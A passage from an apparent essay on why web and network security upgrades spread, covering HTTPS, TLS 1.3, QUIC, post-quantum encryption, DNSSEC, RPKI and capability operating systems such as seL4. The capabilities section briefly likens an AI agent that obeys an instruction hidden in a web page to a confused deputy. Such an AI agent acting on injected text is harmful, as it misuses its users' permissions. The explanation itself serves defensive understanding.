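The government order probably did the least to raise the share of page loads that were encrypted. In June 2015 the White House budget office told federal agencies to put all their public websites on HTTPS by the end of 2016. Federal sites receive a small share of the world's page loads, so converting them can have had only a slight direct effect, though it may have encouraged suppliers and other governments. Most likely, free certificates led small sites to adopt HTTPS, and pressure from browsers and search engines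 persuaded large ones. Small sites are the great majority of sites, but large ones receive most of the visits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents of all three measures for the tools that AI agents use.

The HTTPS share of page loads hardly changed for five years from 2020, although certificates were still free and the labels were still there. Thompson and colleagues found that much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No authority can issue a certificate for 192.168.0.1, because thousands of households use that address and nobody owns it. Without private addresses, the HTTPS share rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Many of the public sites that still used HTTP did so only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. Their owners could easily have fixed this but had never given it any attention.

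### The downgrade that plain HTTP allowed

Those redirects were a weakness. For most of the web's history, if someone in a café typed their bank's address without "https" in front, the browser would try HTTP first, and the bank's server would redirect it to HTTPS. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released a tool that intercepted the redirect. An attacker in the café could use it to open an HTTPS connection to the bank and pass the pages on to the customer over HTTP. The bank's end of the connection was secure, but the customer saw a familiar page with no padlock, and the attacker could read the password. This was a downgrade attack that exploited the choice between HTTPS and HTTP without breaking TLS. Browsers had to leave that choice open as long as many sites offered only HTTP.

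In 2012 the IETF published a defence called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). A site that uses it sends the browser an instruction to connect only over HTTPS for a stated time, often a year. During that time the browser changes any HTTP link to the site into an HTTPS one before sending anything, and it does not let the user click past a certificate error. The first visit is still open to attack, so browser makers also ship a built-in list of sites whose operators have asked for HTTPS from the start.

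HSTS let each site protect its own visitors without waiting for anyone else, but it did nothing for visitors to sites that never turned it on. Those sites matter because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one insecure page load. They put HTTP at about one load in 50. At that rate, a person who opens 100 pages a day would give an attacker on their network about two chances a day.

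Chrome's default now covers the remaining sites. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that within a year Chrome would try HTTPS first everywhere and ask users' permission before opening a public site without it. The change shipped on time, and DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, confirmed on 21 October 2026 that it was on by default for all users. They explain that people often overlooked the old "Not Secure" label, which appeared only after the data had been sent.

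Google first offered the setting as an option in 2022, then tried it as the default for a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, the same default would have made the browser nearly unusable. The default still does not block the attack completely, because users who are in the habit of clicking "Continue to site" can also do so during an attack.

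### Weak certificate authorities

A browser trusts dozens of certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. The system is about as strong as its weakest authority, no matter which one a site buys its certificate from. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from Iran. Investigators counted about 300,000 IP addresses from which users had encountered it, almost all of them Iranian.

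DigiNotar noticed the break-in during July but did not warn the public. The fraud came to light at the end of August, when an Iranian user asked on a help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome contained a list of the authorities that Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government had to quickly replace the DigiNotar certificates on its official websites.

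Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, published in 2013. It makes a bad certificate hard to hide, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Authorities submit each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts, and the browser rejects a certificate without those receipts. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Each log arranges its certificates in a Merkle tree. It computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. Changing or removing any certificate would change this final fingerprint. To show that a certificate is in a log of a billion, the log supplies only about 30 fingerprints, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. At 32 bytes each, they total less than a kilobyte.

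Chrome required receipts for all certificates issued after April 2018. Most website owners didn't have to do anything, because their certificate authority put the receipts inside the certificate. The logs had already proved useful in 2015, when Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Another proposal, DANE, would have sites publish their keys in the domain name system, but it depends on DNSSEC.

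Authorities still make serious mistakes. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that anyone could recover in under a second the private keys of eight intermediate certificates, which an authority uses to sign websites' certificates. The response was much faster than in 2011. Google sent Chrome a list of the affected keys, and according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), this blocked every certificate that relied on them without a browser update or restart. Web security now depends heavily on a few browser makers acting quickly and well.

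### Making TLS 1.3 look old

Browser makers had less control over the equipment between browser and server. Firewalls, school content filters and similar devices often inspect the opening messages of a TLS connection. From the start, TLS had a way to introduce new versions. The browser sends the number of the highest version it supports, and an older server is supposed to reply with the highest version it supports. But some servers and devices dropped the connection if they did not recognise the browser's version number.

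Browsers used to work around these failures by retrying with an older version of the protocol. In 2014 Google researchers published an attack called POODLE, in which an attacker deliberately made connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a 1996 version with a flaw that let the attacker recover login tokens. Because retrying made this downgrade attack possible, the designers of TLS 1.3 needed a version that would work at the first attempt.

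Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014. When Google enabled a draft of it in Chrome in early 2017, school laptops behind one brand of filter lost their connections, and Google had to turn it off. Trials by several companies found that an extra few per cent of all connections failed. Failures at that rate would cut off millions of people, who would blame the browser rather than the filter, so no browser maker could ship the change.

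The finished standard, published in August 2018, therefore imitates TLS 1.2. The old version field still contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the actual list of versions is in an extension that older servers ignore. Both sides send a dummy message that has no function in TLS 1.3. To a filter, the exchange looks like a TLS 1.2 connection resuming an earlier session. Resumed sessions never included a certificate, so TLS 1.3 can encrypt the certificate without causing the equipment to break the connection. When a TLS 1.3 server agrees to use an older version, it puts a fixed marker in a signed part of its reply. If an attacker has forced a newer browser to use the older version, the browser finds the marker and ends the connection.

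The disguise worked, but designers would need a new one for every later change unless equipment makers stopped rejecting what they did not recognise. GREASE, devised by David Benjamin of Google, makes unfamiliar values routine by having the browser add meaningless numbers from a reserved set to its lists of versions, methods and extensions. The standard has always required servers to skip values they don't recognise. With GREASE, a server that fails to do so breaks immediately, while its maker is still testing it, rather than years later when a real extension arrives. Thaler had warned that implementers tend to ignore extension points, and GREASE gives them a commercial reason not to. However, it protects only the places where browsers insert these values, and can't stop equipment from relying on other regular features of the traffic.

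### QUIC

With QUIC, Google went further and replaced TCP, the protocol under TLS. A new transport protocol running directly on IP would have failed on many networks, because home routers and firewalls often drop anything other than TCP and UDP. UDP is a minimal protocol from 1980 that sends packets without checking that they arrive. QUIC puts its packets inside UDP packets, so most equipment forwards them, and the browser and server resend lost data and put it in order.

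QUIC also saves time. With TCP and TLS 1.3, a browser needs one round trip to open the connection and another to set up encryption before it can request a page. QUIC does both in one round trip. It also lets a phone keep the same connection when it moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

Google began using QUIC between Chrome and its own servers in 2013, which it could do without persuading anyone else. In 2017 it reported that QUIC had reduced waiting time for desktop searches by 8% and pauses in desktop YouTube videos by 18%. About 4% of users could not use QUIC, mostly because their networks blocked it, so Chrome used TCP for them. One firewall began dropping QUIC traffic after Google changed one bit in the unencrypted part of the packet, because the firewall's maker had written a rule that relied on the old value. The IETF's version of QUIC, published in 2021, encrypts almost the whole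 header, so equipment makers have much less to base such rules on.

Google ran these trials on the public, so it could measure millions of real connections and reverse a bad change within days. The fallback to TCP made them safe. The fallback also lets an attacker force a connection onto TCP by blocking UDP, but this does little harm because TLS still encrypts the connection.

### The post-quantum upgrade

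The threat of quantum computers has since tested whether TLS can replace its key agreement without another disguise. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private numbers from the public ones. No such machine exists, but an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once one does. Browsers and servers have therefore begun combining the usual method with ML-KEM, which relies on different mathematics. An attacker would have to break both to read the traffic.

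The browser adds the combined method to the list in its offer. A server that supports it can select it, and an older server selects another method. The negotiation mostly worked, but an ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the usual key, so the opening message no longer fits in a single packet. When Chrome turned the method on for desktop users in 2024, it failed with some servers and devices whose makers had assumed that one packet would always be enough. GREASE had not exposed this problem because its values are short.

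Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key agreement for all the sites it serves in 2022, and by April 2026 over 65% of human traffic to its network used it. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives 73% for December 2026. As Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains, a connection counts only if both browser and server support the method. Cloudflare's servers already did, so the growth since 2022 came mainly from browser updates, and most site owners and visitors did nothing. These figures are probably higher than the share for the web as a whole. They also cover only the connection from the visitor to Cloudflare, which often fetches the page over a separate connection to the site's own server.

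Certificates are harder to upgrade, and nearly all of them still use the older kind of signature. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) attributes this to the number of suppliers, old systems and devices involved. Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the present one, and a connection needs several signatures. GeekRadar describes a planned format, Merkle Tree Certificates, that would replace most of these signatures with a short proof that the certificate is in a log, similar to the proofs in Certificate Transparency. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has applied to four of the programmes that decide which certificate authorities browsers and operating systems trust.

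The two upgrades also differ in how much they help during partial deployment. A connection that uses the new key agreement stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer, whatever other sites do. A new certificate adds little protection while browsers still accept the old kind for the same site, because that attacker could forge an old one.

Browser makers have started to set dates for dropping older cryptography. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys of a common older type, P-256, from 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on these keys have just over three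 months to replace their certificates before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

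## DNSSEC and RPKI: signing names and routes

Before a browser can open a TLS connection, it has to look up the website's IP address in the domain name system (DNS), a worldwide directory in which each organisation maintains its own part. The original 1980s design had no protection against false answers. DNSSEC, a retrofit first published in 1997, adds signatures to the answers. It works alongside the old system, so organisations can adopt it at different times, but most domain names still have no signatures.

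### How a forged answer misleads a user

Most devices send their DNS queries to a resolver, a server that belongs to an internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare. Suppose a customer wants to visit www.bank.ch. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .ch, which refer it to the bank's own DNS servers. The bank's servers reply with an address. The resolver stores the address for a while and gives it to everyone else who asks for the same name.

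An attacker who gets a false address into that store misdirects all of those customers at once. Queries and replies usually travel over UDP, and the resolver accepts the first reply that seems to match its query. For many years, the main obstacle for an attacker who could not see the query was guessing a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how to make a resolver send query after query, so the attacker could keep guessing until a guess succeeded. Software makers responded by having resolvers also pick a random port for each query, which raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion.

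Resolver operators could install this fix without waiting for anyone else. It made DNSSEC somewhat less urgent, much as NAT had done for IPv6. But it does not protect against an attacker who can see the query, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

### One lookup with DNSSEC

If the bank uses DNSSEC, its servers send a signature along with the address. The resolver then works up the directory from the bank's part of it, called a zone:

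1. It checks the signature on the address against the bank's zone signing key, which the bank publishes in the same zone.
2. It checks the bank's signature on that key against a second key, the key signing key.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of the second key and compares it with the bank's Delegation Signer (DS) record, which is in the .ch zone.
4. It checks the signature on the DS record against the keys for .ch, and checks those against a DS record in the root zone. The root zone's own key comes with the resolver's software.

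DNSSEC signatures travel with the records they sign, so a resolver can check an answer no matter how many caches it has passed through (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, 2026).

The DS record also shows whether to expect signatures. If .ch has a DS record for the bank, the resolver rejects any answer from the bank's zone that lacks a valid signature. If there is no DS record, .ch provides signed proof of that, and the resolver accepts unsigned answers. An attacker therefore can't mount a downgrade attack by removing the signatures, as they often could with signed email.

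### How many lookups it protects

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025, 36% of users had resolvers that check signatures (the validation rate), and 7% of domain names had a DS record linking them to the chain of trust (the secure delegation rate). If the two rates were independent, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5% (0.36 × 0.07) of all pairs of a user and a domain name.

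Huston, in *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, found that only 3% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names, because most very popular names are unsigned. TechnologyChecker, in *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), reports a higher share for the same resolver, 9.9% for July to September 2026, but suspects that part of a jump in August came from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers.

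Cloudflare Radar also publishes an end-to-end figure, which counts a query only if the name is signed and the user's device either encrypted its connection to the resolver or asked for DNSSEC data. According to TechnologyChecker, 0.57% of queries met this test in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures by default, so nearly all of its users have validation by APNIC's measure. The end-to-end figure is much lower because it includes the connection between the resolver and the device, where an attacker can alter an unencrypted answer after the resolver has checked it. Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues report in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights* that nearly 90% of queries come from devices or programs that do not ask for DNSSEC data.

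Encrypted queries made up 12.9% of the total in that quarter. If encryption were independent of signing, it alone would reduce the end-to-end figure to about 1.3%. The actual figure is lower, so people who encrypt their queries apparently look up signed names less often than others do. The end-to-end figure is the relevant one for an attacker in a café, but APNIC's two rates are more informative about protection against someone trying to plant a false address in a resolver's cache.

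*Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent count of names, a scan of 287.6 million zones. It found that 93.2% had no DNSSEC and 5.5%, or 15.8 million, had it working correctly. Another 640,000 zones, 0.2% of the total but about 4% of those with a DS record, failed validation, which makes them unreachable for users whose resolvers check signatures. A 2017 study found that at most 1% of zones used DNSSEC, so adoption has since grown several times over.

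### Why most names have no signatures

DNSSEC adoption may be slow because signers and validators are waiting for each other. A signature doesn't help users whose resolvers don't check it, and checking signatures achieves little if few names have them. This probably held DNSSEC back in its early years, but it explains less now that a domain owner who signs can immediately protect lookups by about a third of the world's users. A single internet provider can also turn on validation for all its customers. Huston puts validation at the American provider Comcast at 95%, but notes that other providers have turned it off again.

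A provider that validates DNSSEC signatures takes on the risk of other people's mistakes. On 5 May 2026, many names under Germany's .de became unreachable for about three hours. The *Final Report* (2026) from DENIC, the registry that runs .de, traces the outage to a routine key change. The registry's software should have generated one key and loaded it into all three signing devices. Instead it generated a different key for each device, gave all three keys the same identifying number and published only one, so about two-thirds of the signatures were invalid. The registry had tested the software with only one device, so the tests could not reveal this fault. Its monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but nobody acted in time because another fault affected the alerts.

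Even .de names that had never used DNSSEC failed. A validating resolver needs the registry's signed proof that a name has no DS record before it accepts an unsigned answer, and many of those proofs now had invalid signatures. Resolvers that ignored DNSSEC worked normally, so the outage affected only people whose providers validated it. Cloudflare and several other large operators restored service by switching off validation for .de, which left their users open to forged answers for .de names while it was off.

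Two months later, the operator of Albania's .al replaced its key while the DS record in the root zone still pointed to the old one. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) says that Cloudflare tried to warn the operator but got no reply, partly because the operator's contact addresses were also under .al. The operator eventually ended the outage by deleting the DS record. Eleven days after the failure, all of .al was still without DNSSEC.

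Changing a key is error-prone partly because it involves several organisations. The bank's DNS operator creates the new key. The registrar, the company that sold the bank its name, passes the key's fingerprint to the registry, which puts it in the DS record. If the operator and the registrar are different companies, the bank usually has to copy the fingerprint from one company's website to the other's. Misell and colleagues found 3.1 million zones whose signatures had no effect because the DS record was missing.

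The root key is even harder to change, because every validating resolver needs a copy of the new one. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that the key's operators postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 because some resolvers appeared not to have the new key. The second took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, announced that the change had gone to plan, though it was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

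CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) argues that this upkeep deters owners more than DNSSEC's poor reputation does. It reports a survey of 905 domains in twelve sectors, which found DNSSEC enabled on 34% of government domains, 20% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 3% of sports brands' domains. The samples are small and don't measure upkeep costs. Still, the 20% rate among cloud companies, which presumably have the technical skill, suggests that a lack of skill is not the main obstacle.

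Large commercial sites probably forgo DNSSEC mainly because they have TLS, since a server reached through a forged DNS answer has no valid certificate for the real site. Huston points out that the most popular names all have certificates, so it is often hard to say what DNSSEC would add. Their operators seem to fear causing an outage more than they fear an attack on their DNS. In terms of the adoption threshold model, TLS leaves little benefit for a site that adopts DNSSEC alone, while a mistake can take the whole site offline.

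TLS doesn't remove the risk entirely, because certificate authorities rely on DNS when they check that an applicant controls a site. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* that these checks use unauthenticated DNS and HTTP. An attacker who deceives the authority, even briefly, can get a genuine certificate for someone else's domain and use it to impersonate the site to visitors.

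### Making DNSSEC easier and more useful

DNSSEC's defenders hope to automate it as Let's Encrypt automated certificates. In their scheme, the DNS operator publishes the new key's fingerprint in the bank's own zone and signs it with the old key. The registry finds the fingerprint, checks the signature and updates the DS record, so the bank doesn't have to copy anything. A zone's first key has no old key to sign its fingerprint, so the operator also publishes the fingerprint under the names of its own DNS servers, which already use DNSSEC.

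APNIC lists Switzerland's .ch, Sweden's .se and the Czech Republic's .cz among the domains where this automation works. The registry for .com, which has 159.4 million names (42% of the world's total), can't offer it without ICANN's approval. The IETF has published guidelines that should make approval easier.

But automating the DS record would have only a modest direct effect. Misell and colleagues found just 303,000 zones, about 0.1% of the total, that were missing only a DS record. Far more domains have no signatures at all, and the operator's default setting seems to matter a great deal for these. GoDaddy, the largest operator in the scan, had working DNSSEC on 0.2% of its 56 million domains. OVH and the former Google Domains, which turned it on by default, had it on about 45%. Automatic key changes could help indirectly if they make other operators confident enough to turn DNSSEC on by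 default.

Some registries also give a yearly discount for each domain with DNSSEC, which is 10 kronor for .se, 0.12 euros for .eu and 1 franc for .ch. These sums mean little to the owner of one domain, but a registrar with 100,000 signed .ch domains would save 100,000 francs a year. Six of the twenty operators with the most zones publishing automated fingerprints are Swiss, and Misell and colleagues think the discount is the likely reason. Switzerland's registry was also early to accept those fingerprints, which may be part of the explanation.

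Another approach is to give DNSSEC more uses. DANE lets a domain owner publish a fingerprint of its TLS key in a signed DNS record, so that an outside certificate authority can't vouch for an impostor. Browser makers never adopted it, partly because the extra lookups take time and fail on some networks. DANE has done better in email. A receiving mail server announces in plain text that it supports encryption, and an attacker who deletes the announcement can make the sender fall back to an unencrypted connection. A DANE record specifies that the sender should require encryption and which key it should expect. A rival standard, MTA-STS, offers much of the same protection using ordinary web certificates instead of DNSSEC.

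Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities that look up a domain before issuing a certificate have also had to validate the domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has any. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted this requirement in June 2025, with 25 authorities voting for it and none against (*Ballot SC-085v2*, 2025). The requirement closes much of the gap in certificate issuance for owners who sign their domains.

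The rule does not press owners of unsigned domains to adopt DNSSEC. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, tells customers without DNSSEC that they need to do nothing, while those who have set it up wrongly may not get a certificate. Sucuri's *DNSSEC* (2026) reports that a small but noticeable share of certificate requests have failed since the company began supporting the rule. Before the change, Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026* strongly recommended that customers make sure DNSSEC was not enabled on the domains they needed certificates for. The rule makes working signatures more valuable but also makes mistakes more serious, so it could discourage some owners from signing.

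### RPKI: signing who may announce a route

A correct address doesn't help if the network sends the packets to the wrong place. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. Its international provider, PCCW, passed the announcement to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and routers use the route for the smaller block. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan, and the site was unreachable for many users for about two hours.

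The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of IP addresses sign a route origin authorisation, which names the network that may announce the block and sets the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. The holder usually fills in a form on the website of the regional registry that allocated the addresses, and the registry manages the keys. No registrar or outside operator has to pass anything on.

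Other networks use these authorisations for route origin validation. They download the full set, check the signatures and load the results into their routers. An announcement is valid if it matches an authorisation. It is invalid if authorisations exist for those addresses but none of them permits this network to announce a block of this size. It is unknown if no authorisation covers the addresses. Validating networks drop invalid routes but keep unknown ones, so they can still reach networks that have not adopted RPKI.

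Lapses do less damage in RPKI than in DNSSEC. If a holder's only authorisation expires, the route's validation status becomes unknown and traffic keeps flowing, whereas an expired DNSSEC signature makes a name unreachable. A wrong authorisation can still cut its holder off.

Since May 2024, RPKI authorisations have covered more than half of IPv4 routes. They covered about 70% of traffic that year, according to the monitoring company Kentik, because many of the biggest destinations had signed. By contrast, the most popular domain names are mostly unsigned in DNSSEC. Large companies had a stronger reason to adopt RPKI, since TLS can stop an attacker from impersonating a site but can't bring back traffic that has gone to the wrong network. RPKI also had fewer parties to persuade, because tens of thousands of organisations hold blocks of addresses, while there are hundreds of millions of domain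 names.

Much of the remaining protection came from a few large carriers dropping invalid routes. Most networks buy their connections from a carrier, directly or through a smaller provider. If the carrier drops an invalid route, its customers don't receive the route from it and don't have to do anything themselves. If YouTube had signed an authorisation in 2008 and PCCW had checked it, the false route would probably have stayed within Pakistan. AT&T began dropping invalid routes from other large networks in 2019, and NTT and Telia followed in 2020. Kentik estimated in 2022 that invalid routes spread between a half and two-thirds less than they otherwise would. However, a network that validates routes can still lose traffic if it passes packets to a neighbour that has accepted a false one.

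Route origin validation also checks only the network at the end of the path. An attacker can falsely announce a direct link to YouTube's network, and the announcement will pass because it names the right origin. This false path is usually longer than the real one, so many networks will ignore it. But if YouTube's authorisation permits smaller blocks than YouTube announces, the attacker can announce one of those and attract traffic from almost everywhere.

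BGPsec, published in 2017, would prevent this by having each network sign its own step of the path. Its protection stops at the first network that has not adopted it, so a lone adopter gains nothing, and hardly anyone uses it. ASPA, a newer proposal, requires less of each network. A network signs a list of its providers, and any other network can use the list to reject paths that don't fit it, even if the networks in between have not adopted ASPA.

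## Capability operating systems

DNSSEC and BGPsec provide little benefit until many organisations adopt them. An operating system, which runs a computer's programs and controls their access to files and devices, should be easier to change because the computer's owner can replace it without waiting for anyone else. Since the 1960s, researchers have designed operating systems around capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. These systems prevent a kind of error that ordinary operating systems make likely. Few people have used them, though, and much recent work adds capabilities to popular systems instead.

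### The confused deputy

The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. To collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, including a statistics file called STAT. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

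Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to change BILL. But the compiler ran with both the customer's permissions and its own, and couldn't specify which it was using for a given request, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. Ambient authority is permission that a program has only because of the account it runs under. The program doesn't select this permission when it makes a request. The compiler's permission to write in SYSX worked the same way.

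Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Blocking all debugging output to SYSX would have stopped some people who had a legitimate reason to send it there, and blocking only output to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and resources other than files had separate permission mechanisms. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

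With capabilities, Tymshare would install the compiler with a capability for STAT, which the compiler would use to write statistics. A customer who ran the compiler would pass it a second capability, for the file that receives the debugging output. A customer who wanted to overwrite BILL would have no capability for that file, and typing its name wouldn't work because the compiler would no longer open files by name. The error disappears because the customer can't identify a file to the compiler without also supplying the permission to use it.

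A careless programmer can still recreate the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses one party's permission to carry out another party's request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (*Capability Myths Demolished*, 2003) compare capabilities to keys and point out that this can happen when a program tries every key until one works. An AI agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page is also a confused deputy. This is one reason CaMeL, a later agent design, attaches capability tags to data.

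### Sharing access and taking it back

Suppose Alice wants a program to print one report. She delegates access by passing the program a capability for that file. She can first attenuate the capability, making a weaker version that allows reading but not writing. The program can then print the report but can't alter it or open her other files. This follows the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its task requires. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program would usually run under Alice's account and could delete any file she can.

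If Alice also wants to be able to revoke the access later, she gives the printing program a capability for a small forwarding program, which relays requests to the file until she tells it to stop. If the printing program has shared its capability with other programs, they lose access at the same moment, because their requests go through the same forwarder. David Redell described this method in 1974.

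Critics nevertheless kept saying that capabilities could not be revoked. Miller and colleagues wrote their paper to answer this and two similar claims. They thought such claims had deterred people from using capabilities and led some researchers to add unnecessary checks.

Miller and colleagues dispute the claim that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, which most operating systems use. The argument for equivalence uses a table of permissions, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access control list is a column, showing who may use one file, and a set of capabilities is a row, showing what one user may do. The table is the same either way. Miller and colleagues reply that it shows permissions at a single moment, but not how they change or how programs refer to files. In a system with access control lists, a program names a file separately from the permission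 to use it, which caused Tymshare's accident. The lists also usually contain user accounts instead of programs, because programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep the lists up to date. Two programs that Alice starts therefore get the same permissions.

The remaining claim was that capabilities can't confine a program, since any holder of a capability can pass it on. In W. E. Boebert's 1984 example, a program with access to secrets may read public files but not write to them. Another program, working at the public level, has a capability to write to a public file and stores it in that file. The first program reads the file and uses the capability to copy secrets into it.

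Boebert's attack works only if programs can copy capabilities like ordinary data. Most capability operating systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate rights, and for public files the program with secrets would get only the right to read data. Programs in these systems also need a capability for another program before they can send it anything. If Alice starts an untrusted program without any capability that would let it communicate with the outside, it cannot send her files to anyone.

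Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that USENIX Security, a leading conference, had rejected the paper. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list message named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who admired the paper but thought it was cheating a little to answer objections by extending the capability model. His complaint is partly fair for revocation. Alice has to set up the forwarder before she shares the file, whereas she could remove a name from an access control list at any time. A list also makes it easier to find out who can open a given file. Still, the forwarder is an ordinary program that needs no change to the underlying system, so the claim that revocation is impossible was wrong.

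### From a 1966 proposal to seL4

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper on how multiple programs could safely share one computer. The operating system would keep a list of capabilities for each program, and the program would refer to each capability by its position in the list. A program could not forge a capability because it could not write to the list directly.

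Hardy and his colleagues at Tymshare developed these ideas into KeyKOS, an operating system for IBM mainframes that went into regular use in 1983. It was meant for customers who shared a machine but did not trust one another. Programs reached everything, including directories, through capabilities. Hardy had feared that the capabilities would take up most of the storage, but they replaced so many other mechanisms that his systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access control lists.

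In 1991 Jonathan Shapiro, who later co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, began EROS at the University of Pennsylvania to bring the KeyKOS design to PC processors. By 1999 its basic operations were about as fast as those of Linux. Shapiro and Sam Weber then proved that EROS's method of confining programs was sound, but only in a mathematical model of the system. They did not prove that the code matched the model.

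Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, closed that gap with seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel stores all the capabilities and checks them whenever a program makes a request. For example, a program can't stop another program unless it has a capability for that program.

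In 2009 the team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs, which apply to some versions of the kernel, show that a program can't read or change another's data without authorisation. For some processors, a tool also checks that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

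seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works, and that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets stay secret leaves out timing channels, through which a program can infer something from how long an operation takes. The version of seL4 for several processor cores is not yet verified either, although Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on it.

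The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The same team wrote both, so the contrast is good evidence that the proof made a difference. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on seL4, which can still misuse whatever permissions their designers give them.

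The kernel now has about 10,000 lines of verified C. In 2009, when it had 8,700, the team reported that it had taken 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 to prove it correct, plus another 9 to build tools that later projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. At the same effort per line of code, a proof for Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take around 50,000 person-years.

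### Why these systems stayed in niches

KeyKOS had few customers and EROS remained a research project. Companies use seL4 in aircraft and connected devices but seldom on desktop computers or ordinary servers. Four explanations for this limited adoption are common, and some fit the history much better than others.

Poor performance was a reasonable worry in the early 1980s. Intel's iAPX 432, a 1981 processor with built-in capabilities, was several times slower than the company's conventional chips. Later analysis attributed much of the slowness to its compiler and to design choices that had little to do with capabilities. Hardy described his own systems' performance as excellent, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) ranks seL4 as the fastest microkernel in its class. If speed had been the main obstacle, these systems should have become much more common once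 they were fast.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain why none of the ten capability systems that Miller and colleagues name, from several countries and four decades, became a widely used general-purpose system. Some were research projects that nobody tried to sell. KeyKOS and Coyotos, the successor to EROS, were certainly unlucky, and one of them might otherwise have survived. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984, and KeyKOS passed to a small new company, Key Logic, just as customers were moving from mainframes to Unix machines and PCs. Shapiro left for Microsoft in 2009, before Coyotos was finished.

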